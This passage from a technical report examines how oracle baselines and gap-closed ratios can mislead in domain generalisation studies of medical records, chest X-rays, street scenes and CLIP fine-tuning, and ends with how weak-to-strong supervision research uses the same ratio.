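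The choice of reference also affects how one judges the specialised methods. At a mean flip rate of 0.5, the best of them, CORAL, scored 0.872. This matched the cue-ignoring reference, so CORAL had nothing more to gain by ignoring the cue, but it was still 0.091 below the test-only oracle. ERM did nearly as well because the cue was almost useless in training. At a mean flip rate of 0.1, no method scored above 0.400 when Zhang and colleagues selected models on the training domains. IRM rose to 0.733 when they selected on a further group of hospitals, where the corrupted label was pure noise. That is still a real failure, but IRM's shortfall is about 0.14 against the cue-ignoring reference, rather than 0.23 against the oracle.

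In a second experiment, CorrNoise, the cue is continuous. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each patient's recorded weight on admission, centred on λ for patients with a positive label and −λ for the others. The noise imitates a measurement that takes more extreme values in sicker patients at some hospitals. λ was −1 in the South and averaged 1 or 2 over the training regions. The test-only oracle scored 0.959, while ERM scored between 0.209 and 0.556.

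The four all-domain oracles scored between 0.717 and 0.826, so all of them were below the 0.87 or so that ERM reached on the original records. Their scores again follow the composition of the pool. Weighted by region size, the average λ was about −0.05, 0.10, 0.58 and 0.73, and the corresponding scores were 0.826, 0.794, 0.730 and 0.717. (The paper gives two different sets of values for the spread of λ between regions. These averages use the set reported with the results, but the order is the same with the other.)

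### A cue with opposite signs in men and women

Differences in outcome rates between men and women are a more realistic cue than a corrupted label. Zhang and colleagues created such differences in the intensive-care records by discarding patients, as they did with the X-rays. In the resulting Midwest sample, 80% of the men and 5% of the women had died. The rates were 70% and 10% in the West and 60% and 15% in the Northeast. In the South the difference was reversed, and 10% of the men and 50% of the women had died.

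The most revealing measurement is the true positive rate: among patients who died, the share the model had flagged as likely to die. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the rate for women from the rate for men.

| Measure | Test-only oracle | All-domain oracle | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, sex withheld | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.766 |
| AUROC, sex given as an input | 0.896 | 0.826 | 0.652 |
| Men's true positive rate minus women's, sex withheld | −0.179 | +0.110 | +0.249 |
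| Men's true positive rate minus women's, sex given | −0.369 | +0.196 | +0.530 |

*Results in the South after biased sampling, with models selected on the training domains.*

ERM found a larger share of the dying men than of the dying women, as expected of a model trained where most of those who died were men, while the oracle found a larger share of the women. Both models were scored on patients from the same region, so the results cannot both be explained by one sex being easier to diagnose in general. The oracle must have learned the relation between sex and death in the South. Withholding the patient's sex weakened the effect but did not remove it, presumably because height, weight and other inputs partly reveal sex.

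In the X-ray version of the experiment, pneumonia was equally common in both sexes in PadChest. The oracle's difference in true positive rates between the sexes was only +0.022 there, while ERM's was +0.310. Training on the test domain therefore produced a difference between the sexes only where the test domain had a cue to learn.

In the South, a model that used only sex would have an AUROC of about 0.70 if it ranked women above men, and 0.30 if it ranked men above women. Combining sex with the clinical data by the same calculation as before gives 0.893, close to the 0.896 of the oracle that had sex as an input. The experiment has no exact reference for a model that ignores the cue, because discarding patients changed the test set as well as the cue. But the calculation suggests that the local cue added about 0.04 to the AUROC achievable from the clinical data alone.

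This kind of oracle is a poor target for fairness as well as for accuracy. If a method moved closer to the oracle in the South by identifying more of the women who die, it would first reduce the disparity between the sexes and then reverse it.

### How common each label is

The simplest thing an oracle can learn from the test domain is how common each label is there. For an input x, Bayes' rule gives

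log [P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x)] = log [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] + log [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)].

The first term on the right describes how typical the input is of each class, and the second depends only on the label frequencies. Two hospitals may have the same first term and still need different predictions because their label frequencies differ.

Suppose a finding appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it, at every hospital. Half of the patients in the training hospitals have the disease, so the best model there diagnoses it whenever the finding is present, and is right 80% of the time. At the test hospital, only 10% of patients have the disease. The transferred rule is still right 80% of the time, but only 31% of patients with the finding are ill, so a test-only oracle would learn to predict that nobody has the disease and would be right for 90% of patients.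 The oracle gap is 10 points, even though the oracle has learned nothing new about the finding and identifies no sick patients.

Such differences between real hospitals can be large. In the frontal chest X-rays that Zhang and colleagues used, edema (fluid in the lungs) appears in 11.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 26.0% of the CheXpert images, or about 18% of the two collections combined, but in only 1.2% of the PadChest images. If edema looked the same everywhere, a model that had learned the 18% frequency would overstate the odds of edema in PadChest by a factor of about 18. A model that never predicted edema would be right on 98.8% of the PadChest images.

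Whether this contributes to a reported oracle gap depends on the measure. The frequency term is the same for every patient, so changing it leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues scored their models by AUROC, so their X-ray gaps do not come from the oracle having a better estimate of each label's overall frequency. A rarer label can still give a model fewer positive examples to learn from. Changing the frequency term can change accuracy, F1 scores and most losses. It can also change the AUROC when frequencies differ between groups within the test domain, as they did between men and women in the South, because the correction then differs from patient to patient.

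If the transferred model outputs well-calibrated probabilities, a researcher can estimate how much of an accuracy gap comes from label frequencies. They replace the model's frequency term with one computed from the test domain's labels, score the model again, and measure how much the gap shrinks. The corrected model has used test-domain labels, so it is a diagnostic and should not appear in the table as a transferred model.

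### Hospital-specific cues

The evidence that local cues raise an oracle's score is less direct outside constructed experiments, because natural data rarely come with a reference that ignores those cues. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues performed better by distinguishing between hospitals, but only on a test set that combined data from them.

A test-only oracle cannot gain anything from hospital identity, which is the same for all its images. A cue can help it only if the cue varies between patients within the hospital, as the chest tube does in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Another example would be a portable scanner that staff use only for patients too ill to leave their beds, if its images had a recognisable look. Such a cue works just as well on the oracle's held-out images as on its training images. Splitting the data by patient doesn't remove it, because it comes from a practice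 shared across the hospital.

Local cues raise the oracle above transferred models only if other hospitals don't share them. If doctors insert chest tubes at the same stage of treatment in every hospital, a transferred model can also learn to rely on the tube, which inflates both scores. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a model meant only for large American hospitals could do well while relying on correlations that all of them share. The oracle gap would then be small, and neither score would measure how well the models recognise the disease itself.

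On PadChest, the test-only oracle led ERM by 0.123 on pneumonia. Local cues may account for part of that lead, but the published scores cannot separate their effect from what the oracle learned about real differences in patients or image quality. Researchers could investigate by scoring the oracle at the training hospitals alongside models trained there. If the oracle scored much lower than those models, that would be consistent with local cues, though an ordinary shift in image quality could also cause the gap. A more specific test would hide the suspected cue, or compare patients who have the tube with patients who don't.

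### Adapting to the test domain without labels

Eastwood and colleagues dispute the assumption, made so far, that a transferred model should not use the test domain's cues. They argue that a cue with an unstable relation to the label still carries information, and that a model could use it safely if that relation were known in the test domain. Test-domain labels would reveal it, but their method, stable feature boosting, needs only unlabelled inputs from that domain.

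The method first trains a stable predictor on the training domains, with a penalty such as IRM's to keep it from using the cue. It uses this predictor's probabilities on the unlabelled test inputs as provisional labels, then trains a second classifier to predict those labels from the unstable features alone. Because the provisional labels contain errors, the method corrects the second classifier's output before combining it with the stable predictor's.

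Coloured MNIST shows why this works. In the test domain, only 10% of red images have label 1. The shape suggests label 1 in 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% of red images. A calibrated shape model gives those images a 0.75 probability of label 1 and the other red images 0.25, so its average is 0.40 for red images, compared with 0.60 for green images. This difference is measurable without labels and shows that red is now associated with label 0.

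The correction recovers how strong the relation is. Let ŷ be a provisional label drawn at random with the shape model's probability, and let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of the two classes for which it is correct. Then, for any value u of the unstable feature,

P(y = 1 | u) = [P(ŷ = 1 | u) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Here ε₀ and ε₁ are both 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The method can estimate them without labels from the shape model's probabilities. For red images the formula gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is the true figure. The final step adds the log-odds from shape and colour, then subtracts the log-odds of the label frequency, which would otherwise count twice.

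In the experiment, the stable predictor scored 70.6% before adaptation. One round of adaptation raised this to 78.0%, or to 84.9% with corrected provisional labels and a calibrated stable predictor. Repeating this corrected process, with each round's predictions as the next round's provisional labels, raised the score to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for the test-only oracle. A score of 90% is therefore a realistic limit for a method that may study unlabelled images from the test domain, and 75% would be far too low.

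The stable predictor is essential because unlabelled data can make a model worse if its starting predictions rest on the cue that has changed. Eastwood and colleagues also tried ordinary pseudo-labelling, training an ERM network further on its own predictions. On a test set where colour always disagreed with the label, the network's accuracy fell from 7.6% to 0%, because its provisional labels came mainly from colour and the extra training made it follow colour more strictly.

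Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data, their method learns the best possible predictor for the test domain under three main conditions. The probability of the label given the stable feature must be the same in every domain, the stable feature must help to predict the label in the test domain, and the stable and unstable features must be independent given the label and domain. Coloured MNIST is a favourable case because it satisfies all three conditions by construction.

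The conditions exclude some of the earlier examples. In the rare-disease example, the finding is not a stable feature in this sense, because the share of patients with the finding who are ill falls from 80% to 31%, so the method would start from the wrong probabilities. The independence condition seems less strict in practice, since the method reached 88.6% on a synthetic dataset that violates it, close to the 90% that the best use of both features would give. Eastwood and colleagues do not yet have a weaker condition that would explain this result.

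The gains are smaller on natural images. On PACS, adaptation improved the method's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points in each of the four styles. About two thirds of its largest advantage over ERM, on sketches (71.8% against 65.4%), was there before any adaptation. On the Camelyon17 tumour data, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods performed about equally well when properly tuned. An oracle may in principle be a fair reference for adaptation, but there is little evidence so far that unlabelled data allow a model to come close to it outside constructed datasets.

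## When the baseline is lower than a transferred model

An oracle's score can also be too low to serve as an upper bound. The best possible model for the test domain may do considerably better than a test-only oracle, whose score depends on how many labelled examples it was trained on, what its architecture can represent, and how well the researcher tuned it.

Results on Cityscapes show that an oracle's score depends on its architecture. Cityscapes is a dataset of street scenes in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score, mIoU, is calculated for each class as the area where prediction and reference agree divided by the area that either covers, then averaged over the classes. In *VFM-UDA++*, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) trained an oracle on Cityscapes that scored 85.0. They also listed two larger networks trained on the same dataset, which scored 85.8 and 86.0, so 85.0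 is a point too low as an upper limit.

### The sample size at which the oracle overtakes

The number of labels usually matters more. Let e be the lowest error rate that any model in the chosen family can reach on the test domain. With m labelled examples from that domain, the test-only oracle's error is roughly

e + c/√m.

The second term is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample. The constant c measures how much data the family needs, and good pretraining lowers it. A transferred model with n examples from the training domains has an error of roughly

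e + s + c/√n.

Here s is the cost of the shift, the extra error that would remain however much data the training domains supplied. It includes the harm done by cues that fail in the test domain, and also the lack of local cues that the oracle can use. Since n is usually much larger than m, the transferred model has the smaller estimation error. The two models are equally accurate when

m = [c / (s + c/√n)]².

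Suppose a hospital is choosing between training a model on its own labelled images and using a public model trained on 90,000 images from elsewhere, with e = 10%, s = 2 percentage points and c = 3. The public model's error is 10 + 2 + 1 = 13%, and the hospital needs 10,000 labelled images to match it.

| Labelled images from the hospital | Oracle's error | Public model's error | Oracle gap in accuracy |
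|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16.0% | 13.0% | −3.0 |
| 10,000 | 13.0% | 13.0% | 0 |
| 40,000 | 11.5% | 13.0% | +1.5 |
| 90,000 | 11.0% | 13.0% | +2.0 |

*Calculated errors in the worked example.*

The shift lowers the score by 2 points in every row, but the oracle gap equals that drop only when both models are trained on the same number of examples. When the oracle has fewer, the gap understates the drop and can even be negative, so a gap of zero is not evidence that the domains are alike.

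The crossing point is sensitive to s. If the shift added 4 points of error, the oracle would need only 3,600 images to match the public model, and if it added none, the oracle would need all 90,000. Even with unlimited public data, the public model's error would still be 12%, and an oracle with more than 22,500 images would beat it.

The square root comes from statistical theory, and a real network's error may fall faster or slower. More varied training domains or a better method could also lower s, so it is not fixed. Poor tuning adds error to either model, and extra labels may not remove it.

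### Intensive-care records and chest X-rays

In Zhang and colleagues' unmodified data, the transferred model does better than the test-only oracle on one task and worse on two.

| Task and test domain | Examples in the test domain | Examples in the training domains | Test-only oracle | All-domain oracle | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, South | 10,827 | 18,007 | 0.852 (0.009) | 0.878 (0.010) | 0.879 (0.015) |
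| Eight X-ray labels, PadChest | 99,934 | 441,224 | 0.894 (0.006) | 0.900 (0.004) | 0.862 (0.007) |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 99,934 | 441,224 | 0.841 (0.022) | 0.812 (0.020) | 0.718 (0.053) |

*AUROC with models selected on the training domains, and standard deviations over five repetitions in brackets. The counts are for whole domains, before splitting.*

On the intensive-care records (eICU), ERM beat the test-only oracle by 0.027, about three and a half times the standard error of the difference. When models were selected on a separate group of hospitals, ERM scored 0.871 (0.020) and led by 0.019, about twice the standard error. The repetitions reuse the same patients, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat larger.

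With model selection on the training domains, all eight algorithms in the study, not just ERM, scored above the test-only oracle. The lowest scored 0.856, so the oracle was not even an informal upper bound here.

Zhang and colleagues describe ERM's score as "on-par with the oracles" and conclude that the South is "likely not OOD" (out of distribution) relative to the training regions. But the training regions had two thirds more patients than the South, and about 2,020 deaths compared with 1,270. The extra patients could have more than offset any loss in ERM's score from a distribution shift.

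The all-domain oracle allows a rough check on whether the shift lowered ERM's score, because its pool combined both groups, for a total of 28,834 patients. If the shift did no harm, the three models would differ only in how many patients they learned from, and their scores should lie on a single curve that rises with the number of patients. Assuming the same square-root rule as above and equal training shares in every region, the curve through the two oracles' scores gives 0.867 for 18,007 patients. A harmful shift would put ERM below this. ERM's score of 0.879 or 0.871 is slightly above it, by an amount that chance could explain.

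Sample size and the absence of a harmful shift are therefore compatible explanations here. The oracle's smaller sample can explain why it does worse than ERM, and the lack of a harmful shift explains why ERM benefited fully from its larger sample. The check assumes that pooling did not harm the all-domain oracle. If the other regions' data had worsened its predictions for the South, the curve would be too low and could hide a small loss in performance from the shift. Training ERM on a random 10,827 patients from the training regions would be a better test. If it then tied with the test-only oracle, the size explanation would be hard to dispute.

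"Not OOD" is still a little too strong a description of the South. Zhang and colleagues chose it as the test domain because its demographics looked the most distinct. African American patients make up 20.8% of its sample, compared with 8.3% in the Midwest and under 3% in the West and Northeast. But ethnicity was not among the network's inputs, and average age and the proportion of men hardly differ between regions. The scores support the narrower claim that whatever differences exist did not measurably lower this network's AUROC.

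A method that discards unstable features has little to gain in such a case and may lose useful information. Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty weight in several methods on these records, and got the best scores in the South when the weight was so small that the method was effectively ERM.

On the chest X-rays, by contrast, the test-only oracle beat ERM despite its much smaller training set. PadChest has about 4,900 images with pneumonia, for example, compared with about 23,100 in the training collections. PadChest is evidently well past the crossing point on both tasks, and the oracle gaps probably understate how much the shift reduces performance.

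### An oracle that lost despite having more data

Sample size cannot explain every case in which an oracle scores below a transferred model. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that start from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and is trained to make the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. It can then classify an image without further training, or "zero-shot", by choosing the class whose name has the embedding closest to the image's.

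They used a version trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the similarity between the embedding of each image in five DomainBed datasets and that of a short phrase naming its correct class. They discarded images with a similarity below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and above 0.4, because these often had the class name written in them. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if the similarity was above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if it was below. Every method was trained on the unsplit data and scored separately on the two groups.

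| Dataset | Oracle, well aligned | Best transferred, well aligned | Zero-shot, well aligned | Oracle, poorly aligned | Best transferred, poorly aligned | Zero-shot, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 81.6 | 78.9 | 74.9 | 48.8 | 33.9 | 26.3 |
| Office-Home | 88.5 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 61.9 | 63.9 | 48.1 |
| PACS | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 87.8 | 81.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 93.4 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 83.2 | 24.9 | 4.5 |
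| VLCS | 93.8 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 92.4 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| Average | 91.0 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 48.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent. "Best transferred" is the best fine-tuned method for each dataset, and in the last row the best average of any one method.*

On well-aligned Office-Home images, five of the twelve fine-tuned methods beat the oracle: VL2V-SD (91.4%), CLIPood (90.9%), MIRO with MPA (90.7%), MIRO with SWAD (90.5%) and MIRO alone (88.8%). MPA and SWAD are two ways of averaging the network's weights during training. On PACS, VL2V-SD beat the oracle by 0.2 points and MIRO with MPA beat it by 0.3. All these methods keep the network close to its pretrained state during fine-tuning. MIRO, for example, penalises features that lose information contained in the pretrained ones.

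The paper is inconsistent about which data the oracle was trained on. Its results table labels the oracle "Target Finetune", which suggests training only on the test domain, but the text describes training on 80% of all the domains and scoring on the other 20%. If the text is right, the oracle had most of the test domain's data as well as data from the other domains, so a shortage of labels cannot explain why it scored lower than the transferred model.

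Fine-tuning is the more likely cause. The zero-shot network beat the oracle on well-aligned images from Office-Home, PACS and VLCS, so fine-tuning seems to have hurt performance there, even with labels from the test domain. Teterwak and colleagues observed a similar effect in CLIPood, a transferred model. On 8,621 well-aligned PACS images, it corrected 70 of the zero-shot network's errors but introduced 179 new ones.

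Ordinary ERM scored 78.1% on the well-aligned Office-Home images, 10.4 points below the oracle. If the oracle also used ordinary fine-tuning, test-domain data helped a great deal. An oracle fine-tuned with CLIPood's or MIRO's method might therefore have beaten all the transferred models. The comparison includes no such oracle, so it shows only that a transferred model with careful fine-tuning can beat an oracle without it.

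Teterwak and colleagues link good alignment to the cases where a transferred model beat the oracle. But CLIPood also beat the oracle on the poorly aligned Office-Home images, by 63.9% to 61.9%, which suggests that the Office-Home oracle was weak. The PACS margins are too small to mean much, especially if the oracle and the transferred models were scored on different sets of images. That is possible because, according to the appendix, evaluation used the whole test domain.

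The best average among the transferred models is 6.3 points below the oracle on well-aligned images and 18.6 points below it on poorly aligned ones. Much of the gap comes from Terra Incognita. Without it, MIRO with MPA trails the oracle by 0.9 and 8.7 points, respectively. The oracle also falls from 91.0% to 75.8%, so the poorly aligned images seem to be inherently harder too. Some still have wrong labels. In samples with a similarity between 0.15 and 0.20, the error rate was 11% for DomainNet, 12% for Office-Home and 23% for Terra Incognita.

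### Whether the test domain was unseen

Transferred models that beat an oracle may have seen test-domain data during pretraining, which would make the result less impressive. When Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the images most similar to those in the benchmarks, they found exact duplicates of test images. They also measured distances between sets of images and found that each PACS test domain was closer to its nearest neighbours in the pretraining data than to the domains used for fine-tuning.

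A captioned web image is also a kind of labelled example. If the pretraining data includes a sketch captioned "a sketch of a giraffe", the network has already had some training in recognising sketched giraffes. Such a model fits the definition of a transferred model only if one ignores pretraining, and in some respects it resembles an all-domain oracle with noisy labels.

Exposure alone does not explain the scores, however. Teterwak and colleagues also split the images by their similarity to the nearest pretraining image. On Office-Home, accuracy was 86.8% for the more similar images and 78.3% for the less similar ones, a much smaller gap than the split by alignment produced. On VLCS, accuracy was slightly higher for the less similar images. Alignment predicts accuracy more strongly, partly because it comes close to measuring whether the zero-shot network already recognises the image. High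 alignment could come from training on near-copies or from real generalisation, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about which. A high score therefore does not establish exposure during pretraining, although the name "in-pretraining" suggests that it does.

Using weights learned without labels, as Yu and colleagues propose, would not settle the matter either, because the network is still pretrained on the images. DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without captions, scored 87.4% on the well-aligned Office-Home images and 58.9% on the poorly aligned ones when fine-tuned with MIRO and MPA. The captioned version scored 90.7% and 60.0%.

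The same doubt applies to research on driving scenes, where a common test is to train on images from the video game GTA5 and evaluate on photographs of real streets. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, review more than 40 methods for this kind of synthetic-to-real test. They object that methods which add real photographs during training gain a significant advantage and circumvent "the real problem of domain generalization". Yet the largest gains in their comparison come from networks pretrained on vast numbers of web images, which include real photographs. The best mean score over three real driving datasets is 48.0 for a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet and 68.3 for a larger network pretrained with DINOv2, though part of that gain comes from the architecture.

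Someone deploying a model can download the same weights, and benefits from the exposure if their own images resemble those on the web. Terra Incognita is probably a better guide for images the web covers less well, such as a hospital's scans or those from a new set of wildlife cameras. The best transferred method on that dataset was about 30 points below the oracle, even on well-aligned images. For a researcher who wants to credit a method with generalising to an unseen domain, the exposure is a confounder.

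### Recent results on street scenes and medical scans

Results from 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence that transfer often beats training on the test domain. Englert and Dubbelman trained a network on labelled images from four other real driving datasets and tested it on Cityscapes. It reached 83.0 mIoU, 2.0 points below the Cityscapes-trained oracle with the same architecture. They call this network a "cross-domain oracle", but it is a transferred model as this report uses the term, because it was not trained on any Cityscapes data.

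Englert and Dubbelman attribute the remaining gap partly to inconsistent labels. In some Cityscapes images the labels outline the individual bars of a fence, while in others they mark the whole fence as a solid area. The oracle can learn a dataset's labelling habits and score better for following them, without recognising objects any more accurately. They reason that with consistent labels the two models should perform about equally. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. Differences between the images could also lower the transferred model's score by 2 points, and its more varied training data could offset some of the loss.

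Medical annotators differ in similar ways. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) treats the lesion outlines from three hospitals as imperfect versions of an unknown consensus, and estimates how much each hospital's annotators tend to miss or over-mark. When the test hospital was left out of training, accuracy dropped substantially for methods that did not model these differences, and less for the proposed method. Labelling differences increase s, so an oracle needs fewer local labels to match a transferred model. Part of the oracle's advantage is then its agreement with the local annotators.

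The closest recent case in favour of outside data comes from *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), which traces nerve-fibre pathways in brain scans. One model was trained on 20 people from a single site, and another on 20 people from six sites, including the first. On eight other people from the first site, the six-site model had a mean Dice score, which measures overlap between the predicted and reference pathways, of 63.7 (standard deviation 1.5), compared with 62.0 (2.7) for the single-site model. The six-site model also marked more tissue outside the reference pathways.

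The training sets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the six-site model's higher score. The variety of the six-site sample may have helped, but with only eight test subjects, the difference could be due to chance. The six-site model is also an all-domain oracle, trained partly on data from the test site, so even a clear advantage would show only that combining local data with data from other sites can help.

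### Training on a hospital's own records

A hospital with labelled records can train its own model instead of relying on domain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues point out that very few benchmarks compare the two. They find that local training "outperforms domain generalization in almost all cases".

Their tables support this, since the test-only oracle beats every transferred model in 13 of 14 settings. But in 11 of those 13, they had altered the data to create a shift, which gave either the oracle a useful local cue or the transferred models a misleading one. On unmodified data, the oracle won two of three comparisons, both on PadChest.

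PadChest is also unusually large for a single hospital's collection. The South's 10,827 patients came from 52 hospitals, an average of about 208 patients and 24 deaths each. The oracle that performed worse than ERM was therefore trained on data from a whole region. An average hospital training only on its own patients from this sample would have had about a fiftieth as much data.

Local training is the better choice when a hospital has more labelled cases than the crossing point requires, and that number is lowest where the shift most reduces the transferred model's performance. What limits the supply of labelled cases depends on the type of label. Hospitals record deaths anyway, so the limit is the number of patients, while X-rays are plentiful but somebody has to label them. Local training also makes sense only if the hospital intends to use the model on its own patients alone and expects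 its equipment and procedures to stay much the same. A new scanner or a change in treatment could remove a cue the local model relies on.

A hospital can find out which side of the crossing point it is on by setting aside a few hundred of its own labelled cases and using them to compare a public model with local models trained on, say, a quarter, a half and all of the remaining labels. If the local model is behind but still improving quickly as labels are added, more labels may be worth the cost.

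The hospital can also fine-tune a public model on its own cases or pool its data with public data. Pooling gave an AUROC 0.026 higher than local training for the South's patients, but had no clear advantage on PadChest.

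## Reporting how much of the gap a method closes

An oracle whose score is too high or too low also distorts the figures that researchers calculate from it. One of these is the gap-closed ratio, the share of the oracle gap that a method recovers over a baseline:

gap-closed ratio = (M − B) / (O − B).

The fraction of the gap closed is (M − B)/(O − B), where B, M and O are the scores of the baseline, the method and the oracle on the same test-domain data. It is 0 if the method matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the oracle. Accuracy and error rate give the same ratio, because switching between them flips the sign of both differences, but accuracy and AUROC generally give different ratios.

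The ratio goes back at least to Ganin and Lempitsky, who printed it beside the accuracies in their results. On digits blended into photographs, their adaptation method closed

(81.49 − 57.49) / (98.91 − 57.49) = 24.00 / 41.42 = 57.9%

of the gap between the source-only and train-on-target models. Their highest ratio was 66.1%, for a network that learned from synthetic numbers and had to read house numbers in street photographs. Yet accuracy rose by only 3.8 points there, from 86.65% to 90.48%, because the train-on-target model itself reached only 92.44%. Someone who saw only the two ratios would not know that the gain on the blended digits was six times as large.

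The method also failed to adapt from plain digits to house numbers. Ganin and Lempitsky report this failure in the text but give no ratio for it, so averaging their printed ratios would overstate how much of the gap the method closes.

### The choice of oracle and baseline

In the corrupted-label experiment on intensive-care records, three results could serve as the upper reference: the test-only oracle (0.963), the all-domain oracle, and ERM trained without the corrupted label (0.879), which does not use the cue.

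| Mean flip rate in training | ERM | Best method | Share of gap to test-only oracle | Share of gap to all-domain oracle | Share of gap to cue-ignoring reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.400 | 14% (5) | 21% (7) | 17% (5) |
| 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.726 | 12% (7) | 19% (10) | 17% (10) |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 7% (7) | 15% (14) | 50% (44) |

*AUROC in the South and the share of each gap that the best specialised method closed, with models selected on the training domains. The shares are arithmetic from the scores of Zhang and colleagues, with approximate standard errors in percentage points in brackets. The best method is CORAL at 0.5 and IGA, which aligns gradients across domains, at 0.1 and 0.3.*

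At a mean flip rate of 0.5, CORAL's score of 0.872 closes either 7% or 50% of the gap, depending on the reference. At a mean flip rate of 0.1, ERM is so far below all three references that the choice of reference matters less. The all-domain oracle gives the largest share of the gap closed there because it also relied on the misleading cue and scored only 0.767.

The gain from the specialised methods was 0.095 at 0.1 and only 0.007 at 0.5, although they look most successful at 0.5 when judged by the cue-ignoring reference alone. At 0.5, the standard deviations over five repetitions were 0.012 for ERM and 0.010 for CORAL, so the gain is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The gain at 0.1 is nearly three times its standard error, although choosing the best of seven methods probably exaggerates it somewhat.

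The share of the gap closed also depends on the baseline. When Zhang and colleagues selected models on a separate group of hospitals, IRM scored 0.733 at a mean flip rate of 0.1. IRM closes 65% of the gap to the test-only oracle if the baseline is ERM's score under training-domain selection, 0.305. But the new selection rule also raised ERM's score to 0.678, and IRM closes only 19% of the gap from there. Most of the apparent gain came from the selection rule, so the baseline and the method should use the same one.

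### Small and negative gaps

The smaller the oracle gap, the more any noise in the scores affects the ratio. If the three scores have independent errors, with standard errors s_B, s_M and s_O, and r is the ratio, then roughly

standard error of r ≈ √[s_M² + (1 − r)² s_B² + r² s_O²] / |O − B|.

For CORAL at a mean flip rate of 0.5, the square root is between 0.006 and 0.007 for all three references. Dividing it by the gap of 0.098 to the test-only oracle gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, and dividing it by the gap of 0.014 to the cue-ignoring reference gives 44 points. Even 44 points understates the uncertainty, because the approximation is unreliable when the gap is less than twice its own standard error, as this one is. When the researchers selected the cue-ignoring reference on the separate hospitals, it scored 0.871 instead of 0.879. With that score, CORAL would have closed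 117% of the gap instead of 50%.

A ratio above 1 normally means that the method beat the oracle, and a negative ratio that it did worse than the baseline. Both readings assume that the oracle beat the baseline, but on the unaltered intensive-care records ERM beat the test-only oracle. GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training domain, scored 0.856 there, so its ratio is

(0.856 − 0.879) / (0.852 − 0.879) = (−0.023) / (−0.027) = +85%.

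GroupDRO appears to have closed most of the gap, although it lowered the AUROC. Its ratio would be 2,300% against the all-domain oracle, which scored 0.878. A method that improved on ERM would have a negative ratio against either oracle.

Such values are especially misleading when averaged. On the two unaltered X-ray tasks, GroupDRO's ratios against the test-only oracle are −19% for the eight labels and +6% for pneumonia. The average over all three tasks is +24%, even though GroupDRO lowered the average AUROC by 0.007. Dividing the total gain by the total gap instead gives −17%, which has the correct sign.

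Averaging the ratios across datasets can mislead even when every gap is positive. Suppose a method gains 20 points on a dataset with a gap of 40 and loses 1 point on a dataset with a gap of 1. Its ratios are 50% and −100%, which average to −25%, although the method gained 9.5 points on average. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 46%. This weights each dataset by its gap, and makes sense only when all the datasets use the same measure.

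### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio in research on language models. The paper studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model that supervises a large one as an analogy.

They fine-tuned the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset, and used it to label the other half. They then fine-tuned the large model, called the strong student, on these imperfect labels. For an upper reference, they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels and called its score the strong ceiling. Their "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is

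(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

The strong ceiling resembles a test-only oracle because it comes from a model trained on correct labels that the method lacks. But the student and the ceiling model use the same kind of data and differ only in the quality of their labels. The baseline is also a smaller network, whereas a domain generalisation study normally uses the same network for the baseline and the method.

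The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language-classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%.

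Burns and colleagues also tried an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A few extreme ratios affect a median less than a mean, but a median can hide failures, and on some datasets the term helped little or lowered performance.

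A side experiment on ImageNet shows that a better student can have a lower PGR. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6% accuracy, and the students were linear classifiers trained on the features of two newer networks.

| Student's network | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

*Results of Burns and colleagues on ImageNet, in per cent.*

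The ViT student is 3.5 points more accurate than the ResNet student, but its ceiling, the accuracy the same network achieves with correct labels, is 11.2 points higher. The ResNet student therefore came closer to its ceiling, though the ViT student is the better choice for anyone who needs a classifier.

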